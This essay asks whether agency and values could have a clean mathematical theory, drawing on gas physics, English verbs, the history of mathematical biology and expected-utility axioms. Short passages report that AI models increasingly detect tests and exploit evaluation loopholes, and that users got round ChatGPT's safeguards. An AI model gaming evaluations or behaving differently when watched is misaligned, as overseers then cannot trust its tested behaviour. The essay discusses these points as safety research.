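# Should we expect a clean mathematical theory of agency and values?

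## What would count as a clean theory, and a theory of what

AI safety researchers disagree about whether agency and values have a clean theory, meaning a short set of definitions and laws from which one could derive or predict much of how a subject behaves. Some hope for theorems that settle what an agent is, what it values and how it will act. Others expect minds, trained AI systems and human values to be collections of special cases that no short theory will capture. Biologists, economists and psychologists had similar disagreements about living things and human choices.

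An agent is a system whose choice of actions can usefully be described as pursuing goals. People are agents, and so are many animals and some computer programs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI agents use tools and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. The term doesn't specify which people, and developers, users, a particular community and society at large can want different things.

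Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and a number called a weight gives the strength of each connection between units. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It measures how wrong the network's outputs are on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large language model is a neural network trained this way on large amounts of text, and it can generate, translate or summarise text. Its developers know the training procedure and can read every weight, but Bengio and colleagues report that developers still understand the model's inner workings poorly.

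### What a theory could buy

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After civil engineers developed a deeper theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses these figures to argue that AI developers should have to show in advance that a system is safe. Better materials and inspection presumably also reduced bridge failures, so the comparison cannot isolate what theory contributed, but it illustrates the hope that a deeper theory could make AI safer.

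Their proposal also defines what a guarantee would consist of. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects everything outside it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The strongest certificate is a proof covering every possible input. A weaker one puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and a still weaker one only estimates that limit, though the estimate improves as the verifier gets more computing power. All of these guarantees are relative to the world model, so if the model is wrong, the certificate may guarantee nothing about the system's actual effects.

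Without a theory of this kind, developers rely on testing, monitoring and repair. Testers can find dangerous behaviour, but their failure to find any proves little. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a failure, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same driving conditions. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. The usual 95% confidence limit would be about three failures per million miles. The inference also no longer holds if conditions change, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

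Unlike a bridge or a car, a capable AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. They recommend several layers of safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten thousand times. But the second safeguard adds no protection against a trick that defeats both.

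Theory and testing can also support each other. A rigorous account of how networks apply what they have learned to new cases would let developers extrapolate from a limited set of tests, which they now do largely on trust. A theory can also be useful without producing numbers. The essay *How theory can help AI safety* cites Alan Turing's proof that a single machine, given the right input, can perform any calculation that any other computer can. Engineers learned from that result which kind of machine was worth building.

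### Four subjects

People who ask for "a theory of agency" may have any of four subjects in mind, and different evidence bears on each.

One possible subject is the ideal agent, meaning what a perfectly rational system would do given its beliefs and goals. Agent foundations research seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about such agents for use in alignment. A related view, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo named realism about rationality, is that reasoning and intelligence have a simple and powerful theory. Measurements of an actual network can show that it does not meet the assumptions of a theorem about ideal agents, but they cannot refute the theorem.

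A theory could instead describe the process by which networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that one is emerging, and they point out how exposed the process is. In its basic form, each step of training follows one equation:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of weights after t steps, L is the measure of error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises most steeply, and η is the size of the step. A researcher can record every quantity in the equation. The obstacle, in their account, is complexity, because the weights interact with one another and no one has yet found a simple description of the data.

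A third possible subject is the goals that one particular trained model will pursue in a situation its training never covered. Simon and colleagues compare the theory of learning to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it, to biology. The analogy is apt in at least one way. Someone who knows all the physics that applies to a frog still has to open the frog to find its heart, and someone with a complete theory of learning may likewise have to examine a particular model to find its goals.

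The theory could also be about human values, which an aligned system is supposed to match. The proposal for guaranteed safety has to address them in its specification. A rule such as "never take an action that may plausibly harm a human" can be checked only if "harm" and "cause" have formal definitions. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for both, concede that neither is easy to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over them.

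A clean theory of one of these subjects does not imply a clean theory of another. The mathematics of ideal agents could be complete and elegant even if no trained network came close to being an ideal agent. The training equation fits on one line, but it is applied to an enormous collection of human writing, and the network may inherit the disorder of that writing. Two different goals can also fit the same training examples equally well and lead to different conduct later. AI researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the network learns the wrong one. A law for how fast errors fall during training would leave open which goal the network had learned. A machine could also have a goal simple enough to write in a sentence and still be badly aligned, because the human values it ought to serve might take a very long description.

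### A gas

We can judge how clean a theory is by how short it is, how much it predicts, and whether it supports worst-case guarantees. The theory of gases does well on all three, which is one reason people who hope for a clean theory of agency and values like physical examples.

At room temperature and ordinary pressure, a four-litre bottle of air contains about 10^23 molecules. They fly in all directions at different speeds, each colliding with others billions of times a second. Yet the gas as a whole very nearly obeys the ideal gas law, pV = NkT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero and k a fixed constant. Heating the sealed bottle from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%.

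The law can be derived from the molecules' disordered motion. Pressure is the combined effect of molecules striking the walls. In a box of length L, a molecule of mass m that moves towards an end wall at speed v transfers momentum 2mv to the wall and hits it again after a time 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Summing the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives a pressure of Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds in that direction. Temperature measures the same average, since m⟨v²⟩ = kT, and substituting this gives the law. The individual speeds matter only through their average, which hardly fluctuates with so many molecules. Its typical relative deviation is around 1/√N, or three parts in a trillion.

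HyperPhysics' *Kinetic Theory*, a page from an online physics reference, presents gases as a case where statistical methods give precise and dependable results. But the ideal gas law becomes less accurate when molecules are crowded together or cold enough for their mutual attraction to matter. Physicists then use the van der Waals equation, which OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, describes as more widely applicable. It is longer, because it needs two more constants for each kind of gas.

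The gas law does not predict where a given molecule will be one second from now, but for most purposes this does not matter. Simon and colleagues defend the same omission of detail in their own field by noting that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world.

The laws of mechanics allow all the molecules in the bottle to wander into the left half at once. With N molecules, the probability is 1 in 2^N, which is about one in a thousand for ten molecules and so small for 10^23 that an engineer can treat the event as impossible. But this calculation assumes that nobody is steering the molecules. AI systems often have users who deliberately search for inputs that make them misbehave, and an input that would turn up by chance once in a trillion tries can be easy to find for someone who knows how to look. A law about averages therefore gives much weaker protection against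 the worst case in AI systems than it does for the gas.

### The English past tense

English forms the past tense of most verbs by a single rule, adding *-ed*. The pronunciation is regular too. The ending adds a syllable after a *t* or *d* sound (*planted*) and is otherwise pronounced *t* or *d*, depending on the sound before it (*pressed*, *played*). *They played with the trade* (Holland, Brindley and colleagues, 2012) counts approximately 180 irregular verbs. Some do not change at all (*hit*), some change a vowel (*run*, *ran*), and *go* becomes *went*, which follows no rule. A learner has to pick up the irregular verbs one at a time. Small families such as *sing–sang* and *ring–rang* give some help, but they are unreliable, since the past tense of *bring* is *brought*, not *brang*.

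How well the rule of adding "-ed" predicts English past tenses depends on whether one counts verbs or uses of verbs. *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of language* (Lieberman, Michel and colleagues, 2007) reports that less than 3% of modern English verbs are irregular, but that the ten most common all are. *Internal and External Dynamics in Language* (Cuskley, Pugliese and colleagues, 2014) found that irregular forms made up 65–70% of the past-tense verbs used in American texts from 1830 to 1989. Someone who knew only the rule could therefore handle nearly every verb in the dictionary but would get about two-thirds of the past-tense verbs in those texts wrong. A short theory of an agent could likewise be right about most kinds of situation but wrong about the ones that come up most.

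The rule together with the whole list is much longer, but it makes no mistakes on the verbs it covers. We can also check it entry by entry, so for a fixed vocabulary we can guarantee that it is correct, which we can't do for the rule alone. Here a more reliable theory has to be longer, whereas the theory of the gas was both short and reliable.

The list of exceptions changes according to a simple law. Lieberman and colleagues traced 177 verbs that were irregular in Old English, of which 145 were still irregular in Middle English and 98 are today. They found that the time it takes half of a group of irregular verbs to become regular grows with the square root of how often people use them, so a verb used 100 times less often becomes regular 10 times as fast. For verbs that make up between one in a million and one in 100,000 of all verb uses, this half-life is about 300 years; for verbs 100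 times more common, it is about 2,000. So there may be a compact theory of how the list changes, even though the verbs on it still have to be listed one by one.

Later work has made that law look less tidy. Cuskley and colleagues found about as many verbs becoming irregular as becoming regular in their American texts, and attributed the growing share of regular verbs to new words entering the language. *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of German verbs* confirms that frequency matters in German but finds that a verb's class matters too. Single verbs are even harder to predict. Lieberman's group named *wed* as the verb likely to turn regular next, with *wedded* as its past tense, but in the American texts *wed* had replaced *wedded*.

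Even a perfect description of which verb forms people produce would leave open how they produce them. The mind might have a rule for regular verbs and a separate store for irregular ones, or it might produce both from a single system of learned associations. Holland and colleagues observe that either account can fit most of the existing data. Similarly, a theory of what an agent does would leave open what goes on inside it.

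### Prediction without guarantees, and the reverse

Machine learning theory has already produced guarantees that predict little. Classical learning theory gave firm bounds on the errors of simple learning systems, but large neural networks later performed better than those bounds could explain, as Simon and colleagues recount. A bound can be valid but too loose to indicate what will actually happen. The newer theory they favour aims to predict average behaviour accurately rather than set rigorous limits on the worst case. If it succeeds, it will be a clean theory of learning by the tests of length and prediction, but developers will still need something more to certify a system.

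Accurate prediction can even be hazardous if people mistake it for safety. Some AI systems plan with a learned world model, which predicts what each possible action would lead to. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that such a system is safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, its memory, the way it scores plans or the way it carries them out. Planning can make matters worse, because a planner picks the action with the best predicted result and so tends to select the rare cases where the prediction is too optimistic.

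A guarantee doesn't require accurate prediction. An engineer may design a bridge as though every lane were full of loaded lorries in a gale, which makes the bridge safer even though it is a poor forecast of ordinary traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that world models likewise overstate the range of things that might happen, where feasible. But too wide a range rules out useful actions along with dangerous ones. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to narrow the range by having agents learn both a predictive model and a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can check, with a measured limit on how far the simplification departs from the original. The separate pieces exist in earlier research, but combining them remains a proposal.

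## Mathematical theories of life that failed or lasted, 1930s to 1970s

Several elegant mathematical theories of how living things function turned out to be wrong or of little use, but biologists still use other mathematical theories that are seventy or a hundred years old. One argument against a clean theory of agency and values is based on the failures. According to this argument, evolution built living things by keeping whatever happened to work. Human minds also evolved, and neural networks are trained by a similarly piecemeal process, so elegant theories of minds will probably fail too. A fair assessment of biology's record also has to count the theories that lasted.

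Nanjundiah (2005), in *Mathematics and biology*, gives reasons to expect mathematical theories of life to fail. Mutations are random, their value depends on circumstances at the time, and catastrophes have repeatedly reset the course of selection. So although organisms obey the laws of physics, they are not necessary consequences of them. Nanjundiah still thinks mathematics is useful in biology, mostly for narrow questions.

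### Rashevsky's droplet

In the 1920s Nicolas Rashevsky, a theoretical physicist from Ukraine, worked on colloids (liquids with tiny droplets or particles suspended in them) for the Westinghouse company in Pittsburgh. Growing droplets split in two at a certain size, which reminded him of cell division. Abraham (2004) recounts in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics* that Rashevsky asked a biologist at a social occasion whether cells divided in the same way. The biologist replied that nobody knew and nobody could know, because it was biology, which Rashevsky took as a challenge.

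In his simplest model the cell is a spherical droplet of radius r. A food substance enters from the surrounding liquid, and a reaction inside turns it into more of the droplet's own material. Food comes in through the surface at the rate 4πr²h(n₀ − n), where n₀ is its concentration outside, n its concentration inside, and h a constant for how easily it enters. The reaction uses food throughout the volume, at the rate (4/3)πr³qn, where q is another constant. When the two rates balance,

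n = n₀ / (1 + qr/3h)

A droplet's volume grows faster than its surface, so a larger droplet has less food per unit of volume. At a radius of 3h/q, the food concentration inside is half that outside, and at three times that radius it is a quarter.

Rashevsky then worked out when a split would lower the droplet's free energy, which physical systems tend to reduce. Two equal spheres have 26% more surface than one sphere with the same total volume, and surface tension means that creating the extra surface takes energy. A droplet will therefore divide only if the split releases more energy than this in some other way. In a simplified calculation, the energy needed for the new surface grows with the square of the droplet's radius, so if the energy released grows with its cube, division lowers the free energy only above a critical radius. Rashevsky's own equations related the critical size to diffusion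 rates, mass and surface tension, and he went on to consider cells that were slightly distorted or that consumed several substances.

Some physiologists also compared cells to droplets. One of them, Ralph Lillie, tested the idea by exposing sea urchin eggs to dilute seawater, cyanide and heat and recording how they fared at different stages of division. Rashevsky did almost no laboratory work, and he defended this as a matter of method. He argued in 1935 that one can understand a simple phenomenon by looking at it, but that a complex one requires mathematics. He thought the theorist should begin with oversimplified cases, even ones that don't exist in reality, and add the complications later as second and third approximations, because anyone who began with real cases in all their complexity would fail.

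Physicists had treated gases similarly, but Rashevsky seldom got to the corrections. In 1936 he wrote that his field had "a right to existence of its own" and was interesting partly for its consistency and beauty.

His theory of nerves shows what physiologists missed in his work. In 1933 he proposed that an electric current raises the concentrations of two substances in a nerve, one that excites it (e) and one that inhibits it (i):

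de/dt = KI − k(e − e₀)

di/dt = MI − m(i − i₀)

Here I is the current, e₀ and i₀ are the resting concentrations, and K, k, M and m are constants. The current raises both concentrations, each tends to return to its resting level, and the nerve fires when e exceeds i. Because Rashevsky made the inhibitor slower but eventually stronger, a nerve in this model can fire soon after a current starts and then stop firing while the current continues. He did not specify what the two substances were. In 1939 the physiologist Bernard Katz compared this theory with a similar one by Archibald Hill and saw little fundamental difference, except that Hill had tested his predictions extensively.

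Biologists had been wary from the start. Lamm's *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders* quotes two axioms that E. B. Wilson put to a 1934 symposium at the Cold Spring Harbor biological laboratory, near New York: science need not be mathematical, and a subject need not be scientific just because it is mathematical. When Rashevsky spoke there two years later, Harry Grundfest objected that a constant in his formula for the speed of a nerve impulse could change with the stimulus and the apparatus. The Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang, who assessed Rashevsky's papers for the Rockefeller Foundation, noticed that the derivations repeatedly reached points where several assumptions were possible. Rashevsky sometimes chose the one that fitted the biology, but increasingly he seemed to choose the one that made the mathematics easiest. If a derivation contains ten such choices, and each independently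 has an 80% chance of being harmless, the chance that all ten are harmless is about 11%.

He also changed subjects quickly. Between 1939 and 1945 he published on cancer, the locomotion of snakes, visual aesthetics and the sizes of cities, among much else. Alvin Weinberg, a former student, thought that someone working so broadly could hardly bring any model to a crucial test. Politics also contributed to his decline. According to Robert Rosen, another former student, the University of Chicago cut his budget drastically in the 1950s because he refused to dismiss colleagues accused of Communist leanings.

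Cells turned out to divide with specialised machinery that Rashevsky's droplet model lacks. Protein fibres pull the chromosomes apart, and in animal cells a contracting ring then pinches the cell in two. But the field he had organised survived. His journal is still published, as the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*, and Abraham lists Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, among those who acknowledged his influence. Simon admired the effort more than the results, and doubted that any single model in Rashevsky's 1951 book on social behaviour would survive in recognisable form.

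In 1943 the same journal published a model of the neuron by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts, who had attended Rashevsky's seminars. Their neuron fires when the number of active inputs reaches a threshold. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, and "or" if it is one. Engineers later gave such units adjustable weights, and today's neural networks descend from them. The model was much less complete as an account of the brain. According to Lamm, McCulloch himself noted that his results proved neural networks could compute any computable number, but did not explain how the nervous system achieved any particular result.

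### A code without commas

DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit called bases, and proteins are chains of about twenty kinds of amino acid. To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA and then translates the copy. Biologists write the RNA bases as A, C, G and U. In the mid-1950s nobody knew the rules of translation. Two bases can form only 16 combinations, which is too few for twenty amino acids, while three can form 64, which seemed too many. Theorists looked for a reason why 64 combinations would specify only 20 amino acids.

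In 1954, the physicist George Gamow proposed a mathematical theory of how DNA encodes proteins. He imagined amino acids fitting into diamond-shaped gaps between the bases of DNA, and showed that the 64 possible gaps fell into 20 types if certain swaps made no difference. According to Roth's *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, refuted the theory. Neighbouring gaps shared bases, so changing one base would alter two or three amino acids, but biochemists knew of insulins from different species that differed in only one amino acid.

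In *Comma-less Codes* (1956), Crick, Griffith and Orgel addressed another problem, how a cell reads triplets from the right starting point. A cell could read the sequence GACCUGCUA as GAC, CUG, CUA, but if it started one base late, it would read ACC, UGC and so on. They supposed that only some triplets stand for amino acids, and that starting at the wrong base always gives triplets that stand for none, and asked how many amino acids such a code could represent.

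Such a code cannot use AAA, CCC, GGG or UUU. If AAA stood for an amino acid, two of those amino acids in a row would be written AAAAAA, and a reader would also find AAA by starting at the second or third base. The other 60 of the 64 triplets form 20 groups of three, each made up of rotations of the same triplet, such as AGU, GUA and UAG. The code can use at most one triplet from each group, because AGU written twice is AGUAGU, which also contains GUA starting at the second base and UAG starting at the third. The code can therefore specify at most 20 amino acids.

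One of their solutions reaches this limit. It puts the bases in alphabetical order and accepts a triplet if its middle base comes later than its first and no earlier than its last. This gives 2 triplets with C in the middle, 6 with G and 12 with U, for a total of 20. The code works because when two accepted triplets, xyz and XYZ, are side by side, neither misreading is an accepted triplet. The misreading yzX breaks the rule because z does not come later than y, and zXY breaks it because Y comes later than X.

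The mathematics is correct, and it yields the right number, 20, from a single requirement. But Gamow's incompatible mechanism had also yielded 20, so getting that number was weak evidence for either. The number was also partly a guess, because Gamow had taken the first 20 entries from a list of 25 common amino acids, and James Watson and Crick had compiled their own 20 from a confused literature. Crick and colleagues were cautious. They mentioned that cells might instead start at one end and count in threes, and set this aside only because there was no evidence either way. According to Roth, other scientists were more easily convinced, and the code dominated thinking for several years.

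Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961) then added artificial RNA made entirely of U to a bacterial extract that could still build proteins. With radioactive phenylalanine, one of the amino acids, the radioactivity in the protein rose from 44 to 39,800 counts per minute per milligram. RNA made entirely of A or of C had no such effect, and the all-U RNA had little effect on 17 other amino acids. Phenylalanine therefore had a code word made only of U, which ruled out the comma-free code. Nirenberg and Matthaei did not yet know how many bases made up a code word, but no comma-free code allows a word of two or more identical letters, and one-letter words could code for only four amino acids.

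Biologists soon established that 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids and the other three mark the end of a protein. Cells find a starting point and read in threes from there, which is the possibility Crick and colleagues had set aside.

Another of Crick's theories from the same period was more successful. The National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957* describes his suggestion, circulated in January 1955, that small RNA molecules carry amino acids to where the cell assembles proteins. Each would hold one kind of amino acid at one end and recognise the matching bases at the other, and special enzymes would attach the amino acids. Biochemists were surprised because they thought they would already have found such enzymes, but experiments soon confirmed both the carriers and the enzymes. So reasoning ahead of the evidence could succeed even on a mechanism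 that evolution had built. Unlike the comma-free code, which explained a number biochemists already had, this theory predicted molecules they could look for.

### The frozen accident

Once the real code was known, biologists still had to explain why it had evolved. In *The Origin of the Genetic Code*, Crick (1968) suggested that much of it was a "frozen accident". Almost every protein in an organism depends on the code, so changing the meaning of one triplet would damage many proteins at once and probably be fatal. Whatever code early life happened to have would therefore persist. On this view, even the number of amino acids in the code, 20, which had followed from a theorem about comma-free codes, is partly an accident of history.

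Crick did not think the genetic code had to be random. He proposed that it first covered only a few amino acids, and that amino acids added later took over some of their triplets. An added amino acid would do least harm if it resembled the one it replaced, so similar amino acids would end up with similar triplets. Once organisms had many finely adjusted proteins, no further changes to the code could succeed. Crick admitted that this theory was "too accommodating" and could loosely explain anything. He also doubted that selection for resistance to mutations had done much to shape the code.

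Later researchers tested how well the code resists errors. *Ode to the Code* (Hayes, 2004) describes computer experiments in which researchers kept the real code's groups of synonymous triplets but shuffled the amino acids among them. They then changed single bases and measured how much the new amino acid differed from the old. In 1991 David Haig and Laurence Hurst found that only two of 10,000 shuffled codes did better than the real one when they compared amino acids by affinity for water, but 56% did better when they compared them by electric charge. Hurst and Stephen Freeland later tried a million codes, again using affinity for water, and found that 114 beat the real one, or only one after they allowed for some errors being more common than others.

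Freeland, Hurst and two colleagues measured the similarity of amino acids by how often one replaces another in related proteins, to avoid choosing whichever measure made the genetic code look best. None of a million alternative codes did better on this measure. The test is somewhat circular because the code itself influences which replacements occur, though the researchers tried to reduce this problem by comparing only distantly related proteins.

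These results count strongly against a purely random code, but less strongly against Crick's account, which also predicts that similar amino acids will have similar triplets. They also don't show that the code is the best possible. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to assign 20 amino acids to 20 groups of triplets, so even if only one in a million of these were better than the actual code, there would be around two trillion better codes.

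The genetic code offers some support for clean theories, because it shows that a theory can be short and reliable even if no one could have guessed it. Nobody can derive the code from a principle, and biologists had to work it out entry by entry. But the result is a table of only 64 entries that covers every case, and with small variations it works for all known life. A biologist can use it to translate almost any gene into its protein.

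### Catastrophes and stripes

The French mathematician René Thom made a broader attempt in his book *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* (1972). Thom considered systems that settle at a low point of some quantity, such as energy. If outside conditions change slowly, the low point a system occupies may disappear, and the system then jumps to another. Thom's theorem is that with up to four changing conditions, there are only seven basic types of jump, leaving aside unstable special cases. He hoped to use these types to explain how embryos take shape, and much else.

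The best-known type is the cusp, in which the system's state x satisfies x³ − ax − b = 0 and a and b are the outside conditions. Suppose a is 3 and b starts low and slowly rises. Then x rises gradually to −1 and jumps to 2 when b passes 2. If b then falls, x doesn't jump back until b reaches −2. The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied the cusp to dogs that are both angry and afraid and may switch abruptly between fleeing and attacking. He also applied it to stock market crashes and prison riots.

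In detailed criticisms published in 1977 and 1978, the mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler argued that many of these models used quantities nobody knew how to measure and made vague or false predictions. There was also little reason to think that a dog or a stock market settles into a state that minimizes some quantity. These problems did not affect the theorem itself. Physicists use it successfully to describe the bright curves that form where light is focused, as on the surface of a cup of coffee, because light does meet the theorem's assumptions.

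Alan Turing's 1952 theory of biological patterns is harder to classify. Turing showed that chemicals that react with one another and spread at different speeds can form spots or stripes from an almost uniform start. The stripes of gene activity in fly embryos looked like a good example. But Nanjundiah (2005) recounts that the fly makes each stripe through separate genetic interactions, and that the stripes do not appear in order. He presented this as a case of an elegant theory that did not stand up. The theory's failure to explain the fly's stripes did not rule it out for other patterns, and Searls (2010) reported in *The Roots of Bioinformatics* that it had recently gained strong experimental support.

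### Counting genes

Population genetics, the mathematical study of how genes spread through populations, rests on a result that G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg published independently in 1908. If a gene has two versions, A and a, each person inherits one copy from each parent and so is AA, Aa or aa. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 500 people are AA, 200 are Aa and 300 are aa. Of the 2,000 copies of the gene, 1,200 (60%) are A and 800 (40%) are a.

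If people choose partners without regard to this gene, a child's two copies are like two independent draws from the pool. The chance of AA is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The chance of Aa is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, since either parent may supply the A, and the chance of aa is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In general, if the shares of the two versions are p and q, the three types occur in the proportions p², 2pq and q². Among the children, the share of A is 0.36 plus half of 0.48, which is again 0.6. So the population reaches these proportions in one generation and keeps them, as long as it is large and there is no selection, mutation or migration.

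Geneticists can use the formula to estimate things that are hard to observe directly, such as the share of healthy people who carry a disease allele. If one baby in 10,000 has a disease that requires two copies of a, then q² is 0.0001 and q is 0.01. The share of healthy carriers is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about one person in 50. When a survey finds proportions that differ from the formula's predictions, geneticists know that one of the assumptions is false and can try to find out which one.

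Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright built a theory of evolution on this basis in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose that everyone with two copies of *a* dies before having children. The share of *a* then falls from q to q/(1 + q) in each generation. A share of 0.4 drops to 0.29 in one generation, but a share of 0.01 takes 100 generations to halve, or 2,500 years at 25 years per generation, because nearly all the remaining copies are in healthy carriers. Natural selection therefore removes rare harmful genes of this kind very slowly, which is not obvious without the algebra.

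Fisher, Haldane and Wright idealised as freely as Rashevsky. No real population is infinite or mates completely at random. But field biologists could count the types in a population and compare the counts with the theory's predictions. The theory also left out a great deal. It does not predict which mutations will arise or what animals will look like, and it takes as given how many offspring each type leaves. This number is the type's fitness, which later writers would compare with intelligence.

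### The nerve impulse

The British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked on the same problem as Rashevsky's nerve theory and published their solution in 1952. They used a nerve fibre of the squid that is up to a millimetre thick, wide enough for an electrode to fit inside. Sodium is concentrated outside the fibre and potassium inside, and both carry electric charge when they cross its membrane. Their main equation adds up the currents:

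C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current that the experimenter applies. The other terms are the currents carried by sodium (Na), by potassium (K) and by a small leak (L). In each of them, g is the greatest ease with which the current can flow, and E is the voltage at which it stops. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the membrane is open to each substance. They change with the voltage, each by an equation of the same form:

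dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V)n

One can think of n as the share of gates that are open, with α the rate at which closed gates open and β the rate at which open gates close. The fourth power means four gates must be open together. If n rises from 0.3 to 0.8, n⁴ rises fifty-fold.

In the equations, an impulse starts when a stimulus raises the voltage. This quickly increases m and lets sodium flow in, which raises the voltage further. Then h falls and shuts off the sodium, while n rises and lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. Rashevsky's guess that two opposing factors control a nerve was therefore not bad, but Hodgkin and Huxley identified the substances and measured what each one did.

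They did this with a circuit that held the voltage fixed while they recorded the current. They replaced most of the sodium in the surrounding seawater to separate sodium's contribution to the current from potassium's. They chose α and β to fit these recordings, then calculated what would happen if the voltage were free to change. The calculated impulse had the right shape and travelled at 18.8 metres per second, about 11% slower than the 21.2 measured in the real fibre. They had not used the impulse's speed to fit the equations, so the comparison was a real test.

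Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this success did not prove their picture of the gates. Part of it held up well, since biologists later found that the potassium channel has four subunits. The theory has four linked equations and six functions of voltage that had to come from measurement, so it is not especially short. Models of other neurons need extra terms because those neurons have other channels. The equations explain how an impulse travels, but not what a brain uses its impulses to compute.

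### How much the record can support

Idealisation and elegance do not distinguish the theories that lasted from the ones that failed. Hardy and Weinberg's result is as idealised as Rashevsky's droplet and at least as elegant as the comma-free code. Vito Volterra's theory of predators and prey, which ecologists still use, treats meetings between the two species like collisions between gas molecules. But Abraham notes that Volterra, unlike Rashevsky, rejected models that experimental data could not verify.

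Accurate prediction is much of what we mean by success here, so we should be careful about concluding that the lasting theories lasted because they predicted well. A more useful criterion, which people could have applied in advance, is whether a theory could be tested. Geneticists could count genes before they predicted the proportions of the three types, and Hodgkin and Huxley could measure currents before they predicted an impulse. Rashevsky and Zeeman often had no independent way to measure what went into their equations, and critics pointed this out at the time. The comma-free code does better because it was definite enough for one experiment to refute it, and Crick and colleagues wrote in 1957 that it needed experimental support.

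The theories that lasted also had different subjects from those that failed. A population contains many copies of a gene and a nerve fibre contains many channels, so averages are informative, as they are for a gas. The genetic code and the fly's way of making stripes are each a single arrangement fixed by history. Principles of good design are a poor guide to such arrangements, because evolution need not produce the neatest solution.

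At least one theory of a more abstract kind succeeded. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. As Lamm explains, his solution combined a builder that constructs whatever a description specifies, a copier that duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller that runs the two in turn. Given a description of all three parts, the machine builds a new set and attaches a copy of the description. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy. Von Neumann described this arrangement five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA, and he did it by asking what could work in principle, without modelling any particular organism. Researchers in agent foundations hope for similar results about ideal agents.

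These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often such theories succeed. Suppose we count Rashevsky's theory of the cell, the comma-free code and catastrophe theory as failures, and the adaptor hypothesis (Crick's carriers), population genetics and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations as successes. With three successes in six, even if the cases were a random sample and we began by considering every success rate equally likely, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 18% to 82%. The sample isn't random, because textbooks preserve the theories that worked, historians like to retell the spectacular failures, and hardly anyone remembers the many mediocre models. We could also change the count by adding von Neumann or by counting Turing one way or the other.

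A theory of minds may not resemble any of these cases, and if it does, which one depends on its subject. A theory of the learning process would share some of Hodgkin and Huxley's advantages, since researchers can measure every quantity involved. The goals of a particular network or species may be more like the genetic code. But researchers can retrain a network from a different random start and see what comes out the same, whereas biologists cannot rerun the origin of life to find out which parts of the code were accidents.

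## The axioms of rational choice and how people violate them, from 1944

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern listed a few conditions, or axioms, that a rational person's preferences should meet, and worked out what follows from them, rather than studying how people actually choose. In the 1947 edition, they proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the average of a single number. Most mathematical work on ideal agents still starts from this result, and since the 1950s experimenters have studied how far real people depart from it.

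### Four axioms and a theorem

In this theory, a lottery is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The usual modern version of the theorem has four axioms about preferences between lotteries.

Completeness means that a person can compare any two lotteries. Someone with job offers in Oslo and Lima must prefer one of them or regard them as exactly equal. Some philosophers and AI researchers now reject this axiom, as a later section explains.

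Transitivity means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice.

Continuity means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is $1,000, B is $10 and C is death, the axiom implies that the person would accept some small enough chance of death to get $1,000 instead of $10. People already take a small risk of death when they drive across town to save less money than that.

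Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. Suppose someone prefers a concert ticket to a book. A coin toss will give them one of these if it lands heads, and an umbrella if it lands tails. They should still want the concert ticket as the prize for heads, because they get the umbrella on tails either way.

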